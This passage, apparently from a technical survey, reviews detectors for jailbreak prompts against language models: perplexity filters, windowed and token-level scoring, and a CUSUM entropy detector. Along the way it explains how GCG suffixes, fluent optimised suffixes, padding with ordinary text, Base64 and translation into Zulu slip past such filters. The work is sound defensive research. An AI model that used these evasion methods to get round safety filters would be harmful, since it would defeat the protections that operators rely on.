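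In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) studied how models process such strings. They prompted two versions of OPT, an open model from Meta, to recall facts such as which continent a place is on. People wrote some of the prompts, and the others were five-token strings found by AutoPrompt, an earlier search method that GCG builds on.

| Model | Prompts | Correct answers | Prompt perplexity | Entropy of the answer's distribution |
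|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m | Human | 29.5% | 600 | 5.0 |
| OPT-350m | Machine-generated | 43.4% | 40,900 | 4.3 |
| OPT-1.3b | Human | 28.8% | 400 | 4.7 | 
| OPT-1.3b | Machine-generated | 46.1% | 30,300 | 3.9 |

The machine-generated prompts had about 70 times the perplexity of the human ones, yet they produced more correct answers, and the model was slightly more confident in its predictions. The two kinds of prompt also activated largely different units inside the network. So an improbable prompt doesn't necessarily make the model unsure what to write next. These results come from only two small models with no safety training, and the entropies varied a good deal from prompt to prompt.

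### The first test

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, built the first large comparison. They ran GCG for 50 hours against Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, to generate 1,407 prompts based on 67 harmful requests. They added 79 hand-written jailbreaks aimed at GPT-4 and about 175,000 benign prompts. Two thirds of the benign prompts came from a single collection of instructions. The rest included reading-comprehension questions, science and logic problems, requests about Python code, and 6,994 messages from human conversations with GPT-4. They measured every prompt's perplexity with GPT-2 and classified prompts as attacks by their purpose, whether or not they worked.

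Nearly 90 per cent of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. The main exceptions still contained the placeholder of 20 exclamation marks. They scored below 18 because after a few exclamation marks the next one is easy to predict. Alon and Kamfonas excluded these prompts because the prompts did not get past the model's refusals. All the other GCG prompts scored above 200. The hand-written jailbreaks scored about the same as ordinary text, while some benign prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks.

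Because fewer than 1 per cent of the prompts were attacks, Alon and Kamfonas judged their detectors by F2, a relative of F1 that gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

F2 equals 5 × hits ÷ (5 × hits + 4 × misses + false alarms), so a missed attack lowers the score as much as four false alarms. A detector with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 has an F2 of 0.83, while one with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 has an F2 of 0.56. Both have an F1 of 0.67.

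"Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity" compared simple thresholds with LightGBM, a classifier that combines many small decision trees. The classifier used two features, the prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens.

| Detector | F2 on the test set | F2 without hand-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
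| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The best single perplexity threshold was 997. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test set but missed all 23 hand-written jailbreaks.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of the false alarms among about 26,000 benign test prompts. A perplexity threshold of 400 caught nearly every suffix attack but raised about 270 false alarms. That is only about 1 per cent of the benign prompts, but attacks were so rare that roughly four in ten flags were wrong. A threshold of 1,000 cut the false alarms to around 50 but missed about 25 suffix attacks. The classifier raised about one false alarm.

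Length helped because many of the benign prompts with huge perplexities were very short, whereas GCG's prompts never are, since it adds a suffix to a complete request. The near-perfect score against suffixes is less impressive than it looks, because all the suffixes came from one program with its default settings, run against one model, and only about 4 per cent of the benign prompts were messages to a chatbot. An attacker can also change a prompt's length at will.

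### How ordinary text hides a suffix

Perplexity depends on an average, so ordinary text around a suffix dilutes its effect. If the request has little influence on how probable the suffix is, then

ln perplexity(whole) ≈ [ tᵣ × ln perplexity(request) + tₛ × ln perplexity(suffix) ] ÷ (tᵣ + tₛ)

where tᵣ and tₛ are the numbers of tokens in the request and the suffix. Suppose a 15-token request has a perplexity of 30 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 5,000. The logarithms are 3.40 and 8.52, their weighted average is 6.32, and the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 560. The table shows what happens to the same suffix after longer stretches of text with a perplexity of 30.

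| Ordinary tokens before the suffix | Perplexity of the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| 15 | 560 |
| 50 | 129 |
| 100 | 70 |
| 200 | 48 |
| 500 | 37 |

When the suffix follows 500 ordinary tokens, the prompt's perplexity is only slightly higher than it would be without the suffix. Any threshold that allows for normal variation between benign prompts would miss it. Even the 35-token version has a perplexity below 1,000. Its suffix would need a perplexity of about 14,000 to bring the whole prompt up to 1,000, so many of the suffixes in the Alon and Kamfonas data were probably less predictable than the one in this example.

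The same arithmetic explains why their GCG prompts, plotted by length and perplexity on logarithmic scales, lay close to a falling straight line. A later replication with GPT-2 obtained nearly identical perplexities for the hand-written jailbreaks and a similar line for a different set of GCG prompts. It then simulated prompts using only four parameters, the length and perplexity of the request and of the suffix, and the simulated points closely matched the real ones.

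The line therefore seems to come mostly from averaging and need not reflect any special property of the suffixes. The replication also included attack prompts of nearly 2,000 tokens. As prompts approached 1,000 tokens, those with a finished suffix became hard to tell from those with only exclamation marks in its place. A filter that scores short stretches or single tokens avoids much of this dilution.

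### A filter that uses the model under attack

Alon and Kamfonas scored prompts with GPT-2, but Jain and colleagues had each target model score its own input. They took 20-token suffixes that GCG had optimised against Vicuna and Guanaco and tested them on five models. Their plain filter used the average surprisal of the whole prompt. A windowed version split the prompt into ten-token stretches and flagged it if any stretch scored too high. The table gives the results. Its benign prompts come from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions.

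| Target model | Attacks that succeeded with no filter | Attacks that passed the plain filter | Benign prompts flagged, plain | Benign prompts flagged, windowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 0% | 11% | 15% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 70% | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 0% | 6% | 16% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 12% | 0% | 8% | 7% |
| Average | 52% | 0.2% | 6% | 9% |

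The windowed filter let no attacks through on any of the models. These results are for an attacker who ignores the filter, but Jain and colleagues also tested one who optimises against it.

The threshold is the highest perplexity of any plain harmful prompt in AdvBench, so none of those prompts can trigger the filter on their own. If one is flagged after a suffix is added, the cause is the suffix and not the subject of the request. But because a single prompt sets the threshold, adding one more badly worded request to the collection could raise it, letting more attacks through and flagging fewer benign prompts.

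The plain filter's false positive rate ranged from 3 per cent on Falcon to 11 per cent on Vicuna, although the benign prompts were the same and each threshold was set using the same AdvBench prompts. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore give quite different results on another. Jain and colleagues consider dropping about one in ten ordinary requests untenable. They suggest instead using a flag to trigger another defence, such as paraphrasing the prompt, or to help moderators identify malicious users.

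### Benign prompts with high perplexity

Among benign prompts, Alon and Kamfonas found the highest perplexity in single words and short phrases from conversations, especially when these contained code, mathematical expressions, misspellings, irregular symbols or words from other languages. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also list technical documentation and specialist jargon as benign text with high perplexity.

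Short prompts have high perplexity partly because the opening tokens of any text are hard to predict. Suppose the first two tokens of a message have surprisals of 9 and 8 nats. If the message ends with a third token at 4 nats, the average is 7 and the perplexity is about 1,100. If it continues for 58 more tokens at 3 nats each, the perplexity is about 24. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would flag the short message but not the long one, although both begin with the same three tokens.

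Context would help in many of these cases. The conversations with GPT-4 included one-word messages such as "yes", "continue" and "thanks", for which GPT-2 returned no valid perplexity because it had no earlier text from which to predict the word. "Yes" is a predictable answer to a chatbot's question, and a target model can use that context if it scores the message after the rest of the conversation.

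Prompts that contain code, mathematics or languages other than English can also have high perplexity because the scoring model was trained on little similar text. GPT-2 was trained mainly on English web pages, so it may give a low probability to a routine line of Python. A newer model trained on more code should give the same line a higher probability.

Foreign text does not always score high, however. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2025), a survey and benchmark of jailbreak defences, included 315 harmful prompts in Bengali, and all of them passed a perplexity filter based on Llama 2. The way the text is split into tokens may contribute. If a model's vocabulary lacks a Bengali character, that character can be split into several byte tokens, some of which are easy to predict from the others. The predictable tokens lower the average surprisal even if the model handles Bengali poorly.

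### Perplexity filters in recent comparisons

Researchers now mostly use perplexity filters as a baseline for newer defences. *SoK* compared 13 defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It set the perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful prompt in JailbreakBench, as Jain and colleagues had done with AdvBench. This time, 62 per cent of the GCG prompts passed the filter. So did every prompt from eight other kinds of attack, including hand-written jailbreaks, automatically rewritten requests and attacks spread over several turns.

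The filter also did little to reduce the harm, as 10 of the 100 GCG prompts succeeded with it, compared with 13 without any defence. It stopped 38 prompts, so most of those would have failed anyway. However, it added almost no delay and had the lowest false positive rate of the 13 defences on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The low false positive rate is unsurprising, because perplexity does not depend on a prompt's subject and the filter flagged few prompts of any kind.

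Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, reported the same pass rates of 62 per cent for GCG and 100 per cent for the other attacks they tried. Their experiment largely follows the *SoK* setup, so it is not an independent measurement. They blame the filter's weakness on thresholds set with outside data, which carry over poorly to new attacks.

Results were more varied in a separate test. In *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025) used GPT-2 to score six kinds of attack, each with 850 prompts, prepared for five target models. They report accuracy, but this must be close to the share of attacks caught, because it was often exactly zero. A filter that flagged nothing would score about 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts.

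| Attack | How it works | Accuracy of the perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Adds an optimised suffix | 33–79%, depending on the target |
| Base64 | Encodes the request as a string of letters and digits | 95% for all five targets |
| AutoDAN | Evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm | 0–1% for four targets, 23% for Llama 3 |
| PAIR | Has a second model rewrite the request repeatedly | 0–1% for four targets, 10% for Llama 2 |
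| DrAttack | Splits the request into harmless-looking parts | 0% for four targets, 97% for Llama 3 |
| Zulu | Translates the request into Zulu | 0% for all five targets |

GPT-2 treats Base64 text like random characters, and Alon and Kamfonas suggested in 2023 that their approach might detect it. The Zulu result is another case of foreign-language text passing a filter. The 97 per cent figure for DrAttack on Llama 3 is hard to explain. GPT-2 scored the prompts for every target, so the prompts prepared for Llama 3 must have differed from the others, but Leng and colleagues do not say how.

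The low scores against fluent attacks were expected. Pratap and colleagues ran a perplexity detector on 3,000 records from hand-written jailbreaks, and it flagged none at any of five thresholds. The results for GCG are more surprising, because researchers designed the filters for this attack. Jain and colleagues caught nearly all of its prompts, but filters in later tests caught between 33 and 79 per cent. The tests differ in scoring model, target, request length and threshold, and none varies these one at a time, so the cause of the gap remains unclear.

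The threshold may help explain why results differ, because researchers choose it in such different ways. Alon and Kamfonas tuned theirs on a labelled mixture of attacks and benign prompts. Under the rule from Jain and colleagues, which *SoK* also used, one odd request can decide the outcome. *DecipherGuard* (2025) has the target model score a set of safe prompts and places the threshold where it would flag about 1 per cent of them. This method gives priority to limiting false alarms for ordinary users and needs no examples of attacks, but the 1 per cent holds only if the safe prompts resemble those that real users send.

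## Can token-by-token signals show where an attack begins?

The perplexity of a whole prompt does not show which words raised it, and enough ordinary text around an adversarial suffix brings it back to normal. A detector that scores each token separately can find a short attack in a long prompt and mark its position, so a system could remove the suffix or examine only the suspicious part. But single-token scores are noisy, so the detector has to combine the scores of neighbouring tokens without including so much ordinary text that it hides the attack.

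### The length of the window

The windowed filter tested by Jain and colleagues scores a prompt by the highest average surprisal in any of its w-token stretches:

score(x) = max over stretches of [ (1/w) × Σ surprisal ]

A 20-token suffix can then score as high after 500 ordinary tokens as after 15, but the choice of w matters a great deal. Suppose ordinary tokens have a surprisal of 3 nats, an attack contains five consecutive tokens at 8 nats, and a benign prompt contains a surname with one token at 12 nats.

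| Window length | Highest average, attack | Highest average, benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 12.00 |
| 5 | 8.00 | 4.80 |
| 10 | 5.50 | 3.90 |
| 20 | 4.25 | 3.45 |

With a window of one token, the surname scores higher than the attack. The attack stands out most when the window is as long as the attack, and the gap narrows as longer windows include more ordinary text. In the table, the attack also starts at the beginning of a window. If it is split across two five-token windows, three tokens in one and two in the next, its highest average drops from 8 to 6.

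Jain and colleagues found a similar dependence with suffixes optimised for both low perplexity and compliance. Almost all of the 20-token suffixes passed the plain filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. A ten-token window let through 17 per cent of the 20-token suffixes, compared with 32 per cent of the ten-token suffixes and 27 per cent of the five-token ones. The ten-token suffixes were also the most effective jailbreaks, succeeding 52 per cent of the time. A ten-token window worked best on average, but the attacker chooses the suffix length after the defender has chosen the window.

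Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compared windows of 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens. They scored each window using a table of how often each token follows another in about a trillion tokens of text, instead of using a neural network. For each window size, they set the threshold so that 99.9 per cent of windows of natural text passed. The filter caught all 95 GCG suffixes at both 8 and 16 tokens, and they chose 8.

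That threshold worked well for English but not for every language. Of 300 harmful requests, the filter rejected one in English, 69 per cent of the Finnish translations and 29 per cent of the German ones, but none of the Korean or Chinese ones. Attacks with suffixes optimised to get past a windowed filter succeeded 62 per cent of the time on Llama 2 7B, compared with 90 per cent without a filter.

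Some benign content, such as code and mathematics, has long runs of high surprisal that no window length can smooth out. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's Gemini models, also warns about code and mathematics. A score such as S2, which subtracts the model's entropy from each token's surprisal, might help with some of these runs, but a detector would still need a rule for combining the token scores.

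### A label for every token

A detector that decides token by token which part of a prompt belongs to an attack does not need a fixed window. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023; workshop version 2025) proposes two methods for doing this. Both assume that attack tokens are improbable and appear in unbroken runs.

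The first method gives each token one of two labels, normal or adversarial, and searches for the labelling with the lowest total cost:

total cost = Σ over normal tokens of surprisal + Σ over adversarial tokens of (ln N + μ) + λ × number of label changes

The penalty for labeling a token normal is its surprisal under a language model, which is low for predictable text. The search that produces an adversarial suffix is too complicated to model, so Hu and colleagues assumed that it picks at random from the N printable tokens in the vocabulary. Each token then has a probability of 1/N under the adversarial label, which gives a penalty of ln N. The setting μ raises or lowers the penalty for every adversarial label, and λ is an added penalty for every switch between labels.

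The method chooses the labels with the lowest total penalty. A token labelled normal adds its surprisal to the penalty. With 50,000 printable tokens, ln N is 10.8, so at the default settings of μ = −1 and λ = 20, a token labelled adversarial adds 9.8, and each change of label adds 20. A rare name in the middle of a sentence may have a surprisal of 18, so labelling it adversarial would reduce the penalty by 8.2. But that requires two label changes, which add 40, so the method labels the name normal. Labelling a 20-token suffix with an average surprisal of 12 as adversarial would reduce the penalty by 44. The suffix runs to the end of the prompt, so this requires only one label change, which adds 20, and the method labels the suffix adversarial. This includes any easily predicted tokens inside it, because labelling one of them normal would require two more changes.

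At these settings, a fluent suffix with an average surprisal of 5 would never be labeled adversarial. Each of its tokens fits the normal label better than the adversarial one, and a longer suffix widens the difference. Because the method assumes that adversarial tokens are random, it can detect only gibberish.

The first token of a prompt is usually hard to predict, so Hu and colleagues score it equally under both labels. Its label then depends only on the label of the second token.

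A 100-token prompt has about 10³⁰ possible labellings, too many to try them all. Instead, the software goes through the prompt once and records, at each token, the lowest total penalty for ending there with each of the two labels. It then works backwards from the end to recover the best labelling. The time this takes is proportional to the length of the prompt.

The second method uses the same costs in a probabilistic graphical model, a way of describing how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Here each token's label depends on its surprisal and on the labels next to it:

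p(labels | text) ∝ exp( −total cost )

The probability that a token belongs to an attack is the sum of the probabilities of all the labellings that mark it as adversarial. The same calculation gives the probability that the prompt contains no adversarial tokens. In one example, this probability was 0.99997 for a request for a plan to steal from a charity, and it fell to 9.8 × 10⁻²⁸ when a GCG suffix was added.

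Such a tiny number should not be read as the real odds of a false alarm, because the calculation assumes every token comes from either a language model or a random draw. Some benign text fits neither, such as a long line of code or a message in a language the scoring model handles badly, and could get an equally extreme result.

Hu and colleagues tested both methods on 107 harmful requests with GCG suffixes and 107 plain harmful requests. Both methods classified every prompt correctly with all eight scoring models (four sizes of GPT-2 and four versions of Llama 2). They also located the suffix fairly well. With the smallest GPT-2 and the default settings, the first method marked 98 per cent of the adversarial tokens, and 89 per cent of the tokens it marked were adversarial. With settings tuned for each model, the token-level F1 was 0.98 on the smallest GPT-2 and above 0.99 on all the Llama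 2 models.

These results come from an easy test. The prompts without adversarial suffixes were harmful requests in tidy English, with no code, foreign languages or one-word messages, so the test could not measure how often ordinary users would trigger an alarm. Hu and colleagues also chose the tuned settings that gave the best overlap between the marked tokens and the real suffixes, and they mention no separate data for the final test, so the tuned scores for locating suffixes may be somewhat too high. The methods take little computing power, however, because the smallest GPT-2 uses less than a gigabyte of memory and runs on an ordinary processor.

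### A running sum of entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues designed their detector, CPD Online, to catch fluent adversarial suffixes as well as gibberish ones. CPD stands for change-point detection, the statistical problem of finding where a series of measurements starts to behave differently. CPD Online tracks the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at each token of the user's message. Alshaalan and Rodrigues expect a suffix to raise the entropy and keep it raised, whereas ordinary text produces brief spikes.

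The detector first needs to know what entropy is normal. It takes the entropies at the tokens of the system prompt and calculates their median μ₀. It then measures their spread by taking the distance of each entropy from the median, finding the median of those distances and multiplying it by 1.4826:

σ₀ = 1.4826 × median( | Hᵢ − μ₀ | )

The factor makes σ₀ equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. Suppose a very short system prompt has entropies of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 4.0. The median is 1.5, the distances from it are 1.0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 2.5, and their median is 0.5, so σ₀ is 0.74. The ordinary standard deviation is 1.35, mostly because of the 4.0. Using medians keeps a few unusual positions in the system prompt from distorting the baseline.

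The detector then standardises the entropy at each user token:

Zₜ = ( Hₜ − μ₀ ) ÷ σ₀

A user token with an entropy of 2.3 would have a Z of 1.1 in this example. The last step adds the standardised values up as the model reads the message:

Wₜ = max( 0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k ), starting from W₀ = 0

The detector keeps a running sum, W, and raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. At every token it subtracts a constant k, called the slack, which the main experiments set to zero. W can never fall below zero, so a long stretch of low entropy does not delay a later alarm. The statistician E. S. Page published this test, called CUSUM (for cumulative sum), in 1954.

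The following 11-token message shows how a spike and a steady shift affect the sum when k = 0 and h = 5.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 3.0 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| W | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.6 |

The spike at the first token lifts W to 3, but the next three values are below normal and bring it back to zero. From the fifth token, every value is 0.8. None of these values is unusual alone, but their sum crosses the threshold at the seventh. A detector that used only the highest value would have picked the first token.

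The detector estimates that the suffix starts at the token right after W was last zero before the alarm. In the table, that is token 5, which is correct. The estimate can be too early. If the steady run had begun at token 4, while W was still 1.3, the alarm would have come at token 8. The detector would then have given token 1 as the start, because W had not returned to zero after the first token.

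Real thresholds are much higher than 5. The Alshaalan and Rodrigues poster uses h = 43.9 for its plots of Llama 2 7B. With a steady shift of 0.8 per token, W would take 55 tokens to reach that level, and a 20-token suffix would need an average Z of about 2.2 to reach it. In the plots, W rises abruptly after the start of a GCG suffix and more gradually with fluent suffixes.

The threshold may be high partly because the method uses the median. In the tiny system prompt above, the average entropy is 1.8 and the median is 1.5, so the average Z is above zero, and even a message that perfectly resembled the system prompt would push W upwards. The same would happen in any deployment where a few positions have very high entropy. Even without this drift, W fluctuates, and a long benign message has more chances to reach the threshold than a short one.

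The slack k is meant to control this. With k = 0.5, the steady shift in the table would add only 0.3 per token and take 17 tokens to reach 5, but small random rises would die away faster. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tried k = −0.5, which adds half a unit at every token and so makes the score depend more on length. This setting gave the best F1 on all six models, but they do not use it for their main results because it lies outside the standard test.

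The labelling method from Hu and colleagues does something similar for a suffix at the end of a prompt. At the default settings, it adds up how far each surprisal exceeds 9.8 and compares the total with λ. The important difference is that Hu and colleagues measure tokens against random text, while CPD Online measures them against ordinary text and so can detect a moderate but lasting shift.

### How well the running sum works

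The benchmark contains 1,012 attacks from five programs that add suffixes to harmful requests. GCG, AutoDAN and AutoDAN-HGA supplied 200 each, AdvPrompter supplied 312, and BEAST supplied 100. AutoDAN here means a program that writes a suffix from left to right and favours readable tokens. AutoDAN-HGA extends a different program with the same name, which uses a genetic algorithm. AdvPrompter trains a smaller language model to write suffixes, and BEAST keeps several promising candidates at each step of its search.

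Half of the 1,012 benign prompts came from TyDiQA, a collection of questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues divided the range of perplexity into 70 bins and chose benign prompts so that each bin held about the same share of them as of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST prompts. As a result, whole-prompt perplexity was near chance at telling attacks from benign prompts. For the windowed filter and CPD Online, they chose thresholds on four fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times.

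The windowed filter was tested with windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens, and the reported results for each model use the window with the best test F1. This favors the filter, because the window was chosen using the test results.

| Model | Best window | Windowed filter, F1 / AUROC | CPD Online, F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 10 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
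| Vicuna 7B | 1 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 10 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.91 |

CPD Online did clearly better on the two Llama models. On the Vicuna and Qwen models, its lead in F1 was 0 to 0.06, smaller than the standard deviation of its F1 across the five test sets (0.08 to 0.11). For comparison, flagging every prompt gives an F1 of 0.67. On Vicuna 7B, scoring each prompt by its most surprising token gave a higher AUROC than CPD Online.

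Even with an F1 of 0.82, the detector raises many false alarms. The published figures for Llama 2 7B imply that it caught about 85 per cent of the attacks and flagged about 22 per cent of the benign prompts. Its advantage over windowed filters is more convincing when benign prompts have high perplexity. Across the six models, its average F1 stayed at 0.81 to 0.82 when Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced the benign prompts with ones that had two and then three times the perplexity. The best windowed filter fell from 0.77 to 0.74, even though they chose new thresholds for each set.

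### Adding up matters more than the signal

CPD Online replaces the windowed filter's surprisal with entropy and its window with a running sum. To separate the effects of these two changes, Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried each signal with each method on Llama 2 7B.

| Method | Surprisal, F1 / AUROC | Entropy, F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum, k = 0 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Highest single token | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.71 |

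The running sum raised F1 by 0.14 with surprisal and by 0.12 with entropy. Entropy gave a lower F1 than surprisal with every method tested. The best result in the table therefore comes from surprisal, which perplexity filters have used since 2023, and the detector the paper recommends is second best. The paper concludes that the running sum is the main source of the improvement.

Token-by-token surprisal works well even on prompts chosen to have the same perplexity, because prompts with the same average surprisal can differ in where their high-surprisal tokens fall. Suppose two 30-token prompts both have an average surprisal of 4 nats, and so the same perplexity. In the benign prompt, every token has a surprisal of 4 nats. The attack has a 15-token request at 3 nats per token, followed by a 15-token suffix at 5 nats per token. A running sum of surprisal minus 4, reset to zero whenever it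 would go negative, stays at zero throughout the benign prompt. In the attack, it stays at zero during the request and then climbs to 15 over the suffix.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy for the rest of the paper because, they say, a system prompt can provide a baseline for entropy but not for surprisal. It is not clear why, since the tokens of a system prompt have surprisals too. This experiment does not support preferring entropy as a detection signal, though the argument that an attacker needs positions with high entropy may still be right. The experiment covered only one model, and the ranking could be different on others.

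Other researchers have applied the same running sum to different signals. *SafeDream* (2026) applies it to risk scores for the successive turns of a conversation. It subtracts the average score for benign conversations at each turn, so that an attack spread over several mildly suspicious messages can raise an alarm. *STAR* (2026) applies the sum to changes in token probabilities during a model's reasoning, to find hidden triggers.

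### Where the alarms fall

Alshaalan and Rodrigues report that 79.6 per cent of CPD Online's alarms on Llama 2 7B fell inside the adversarial suffix, compared with 17 to 46 per cent for the windowed filters. These percentages include alarms on benign prompts, which have no suffix. Benign prompts accounted for the other 20.4 per cent of CPD Online's alarms, so every alarm it raised on an attack fell inside the suffix.

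Separating false alarms from badly placed ones makes the comparison clearer. The last column below is recalculated from the published percentages.

| Detector | Benign share of all flagged prompts | Caught attacks with no alarm before the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| CPD Online | 20% | 100% |
| Window of 1 | 39% | 76% |
| Window of 5 | 37% | 63% |
| Window of 10 | 40% | 40% |
| Window of 15 | 34% | 58% |
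| Window of 20 | 45% | 31% |

Part of the difference comes from the way the test counts alarms. If a ten-token window contains the last four tokens of the request and the first six of the suffix, an alarm on it counts as starting before the suffix, even though the filter has found the attack. Longer windows are more likely to cross this boundary. A single-token window cannot cross it, but in about a quarter of the attacks the filter caught with that window, it also flagged a token in the request.

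CPD Online's perfect score may be partly due to its high threshold. The harmful requests in this kind of benchmark are usually one sentence long. With a threshold of 43.9, a 15-token request would need an average Z of about 2.9 to set off an alarm before the suffix began. A suffix at the end of a long message would be a harder test, because the sum could build up over more innocent text.

The test also measures where the detector raises an alarm, not how accurately it estimates the first token of the suffix. That estimate is more useful for removing an attack. An alarm on the fortieth token of a suffix is inside the suffix, but removing only the text after it would leave most of the attack in place.

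### Unfamiliar attacks and a rival detector

In the main benchmark, the data used to choose thresholds included examples from all five attack programs. To see how well a threshold works on an unfamiliar attack, Alshaalan and Rodrigues left out one program at a time, chose the threshold using the others and the benign prompts, and tested on the missing program. They repeated this with pools of three, four and five programs.

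| Attack programs in the pool | CPD Online, k = 0 | CPD Online, k = −0.5 | Best windowed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

These average F1 scores are low partly because there are few attacks from any single program compared with benign prompts, so even a modest false positive rate greatly lowers precision. The AUROC of both detectors stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 with k = −0.5. CPD Online leads the windowed filter by about 0.02 to 0.03 at that setting, which the main results leave out, but the lead disappears at the standard setting, k = 0. The windowed filter was again given the best window for each test, which someone running it on new attacks would not know. The two detectors therefore seem about equally good at transferring a threshold to a new kind of suffix.

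A smaller comparison tested CPD Online against single-pass detection (SPD), which Candogan and colleagues published in 2025. Both need only one run of the model over the prompt, but SPD learns from labelled examples of attacks. On an earlier set of prompts for Llama 2 7B, CPD Online had an F1 of 0.82 and SPD 0.78, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. On attacks released with SPD, CPD Online had an F1 of 0.98 and SPD 0.90.

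Alshaalan and Rodrigues call this supporting evidence and leave a full comparison on their main benchmark to later work. For the SPD attacks, they chose CPD Online's threshold using half of the same data but ran SPD as its developers released it, which may have helped CPD Online. The rise from 0.82 to 0.98 for the same detector also suggests that the choice of prompts affects the score more than the choice between the two detectors.

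### Limits

The six models have 7 to 14 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so they are much smaller and older than the models behind today's leading chatbots. It is not yet known whether suffixes shift the entropy of newer models in the same way. Even if they do, the threshold would have to be set again, because the baseline depends on the model and the system prompt. A one-line system prompt would provide few entropies from which to estimate a median and a spread.

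All the attacks add a suffix to the user's message. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave attacks at the beginning of a prompt and instructions planted in retrieved documents to future work. The method also needs something to change partway through. A hand-written role-play that fills the whole message has no switch from request to suffix, and if its entropy is similar to the system prompt's, the sum does not build up.

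The detector needs the full next-token distribution at every position, which a company can obtain for its own model but an outside customer often cannot. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that repeated sampling might estimate this distribution, but they have not tested this. Outside customers can more easily run the windowed filter and the methods from Hu and colleagues, because these can score the prompt with a separate small model.

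Page's test is mathematically guaranteed to detect a change at least as soon as any other test with the same rate of false alarms. The guarantee requires that the measurements are independent and that the test sums likelihood ratios, which compare how probable each measurement is before and after the change. Successive tokens depend heavily on each other, and entropy is not a likelihood ratio, so Alshaalan and Rodrigues claim no such guarantee for CPD Online. They recommend it as a first check, for example to choose which prompts a guard model should examine. They also warn that attackers could search for suffixes that keep entropy close to the baseline. None of the attack programs in their benchmark was designed to do this.

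## Does the uncertainty of the model's reply reveal an attack?

A detector that analyzes the prompt depends on how the attacker words it, and may miss a role-play written in smooth English. Other detectors analyze the model's probabilities for the first token or first few tokens of its reply, and treat unusually high uncertainty there as a warning sign.

### Why a disguised request might make the reply less certain

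Safety training teaches a model to refuse openly harmful requests, and many models do so in a few stock phrases. After such a request, nearly all the probability for the first token goes to the start of a refusal. If disguising the request weakens the refusal without removing it, the start of a refusal and the start of a compliant reply may both be probable.

The paper *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* suggests this conflict as one reason jailbreaks lower a model's confidence in its first token. It also suggests that the attack may draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, or that the prompt may be too unlike the training data.

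The conflict is easy to put into numbers. These first-token probabilities are invented.

| Prompt | Refusal opening | Agreeable opening | Anything else | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Disguised request, refusal weakened | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Disguised request, refusal gone | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Entropy is high only in the middle row. It is the same in the other two rows, although the model refuses in one and complies in the other. A very effective attack could therefore produce the same entropy as a plain request.

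Optimised suffixes aim for the bottom row. GCG searches for tokens that minimise the surprisal of an agreeable opening, so the better the search works, the more certain that opening becomes. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, work through this for a one-token target such as "Sure". The derivative of −ln p(Sure) with respect to the model's raw score for a token is

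p(Sure) − 1 for "Sure", and p(t) for any other token t

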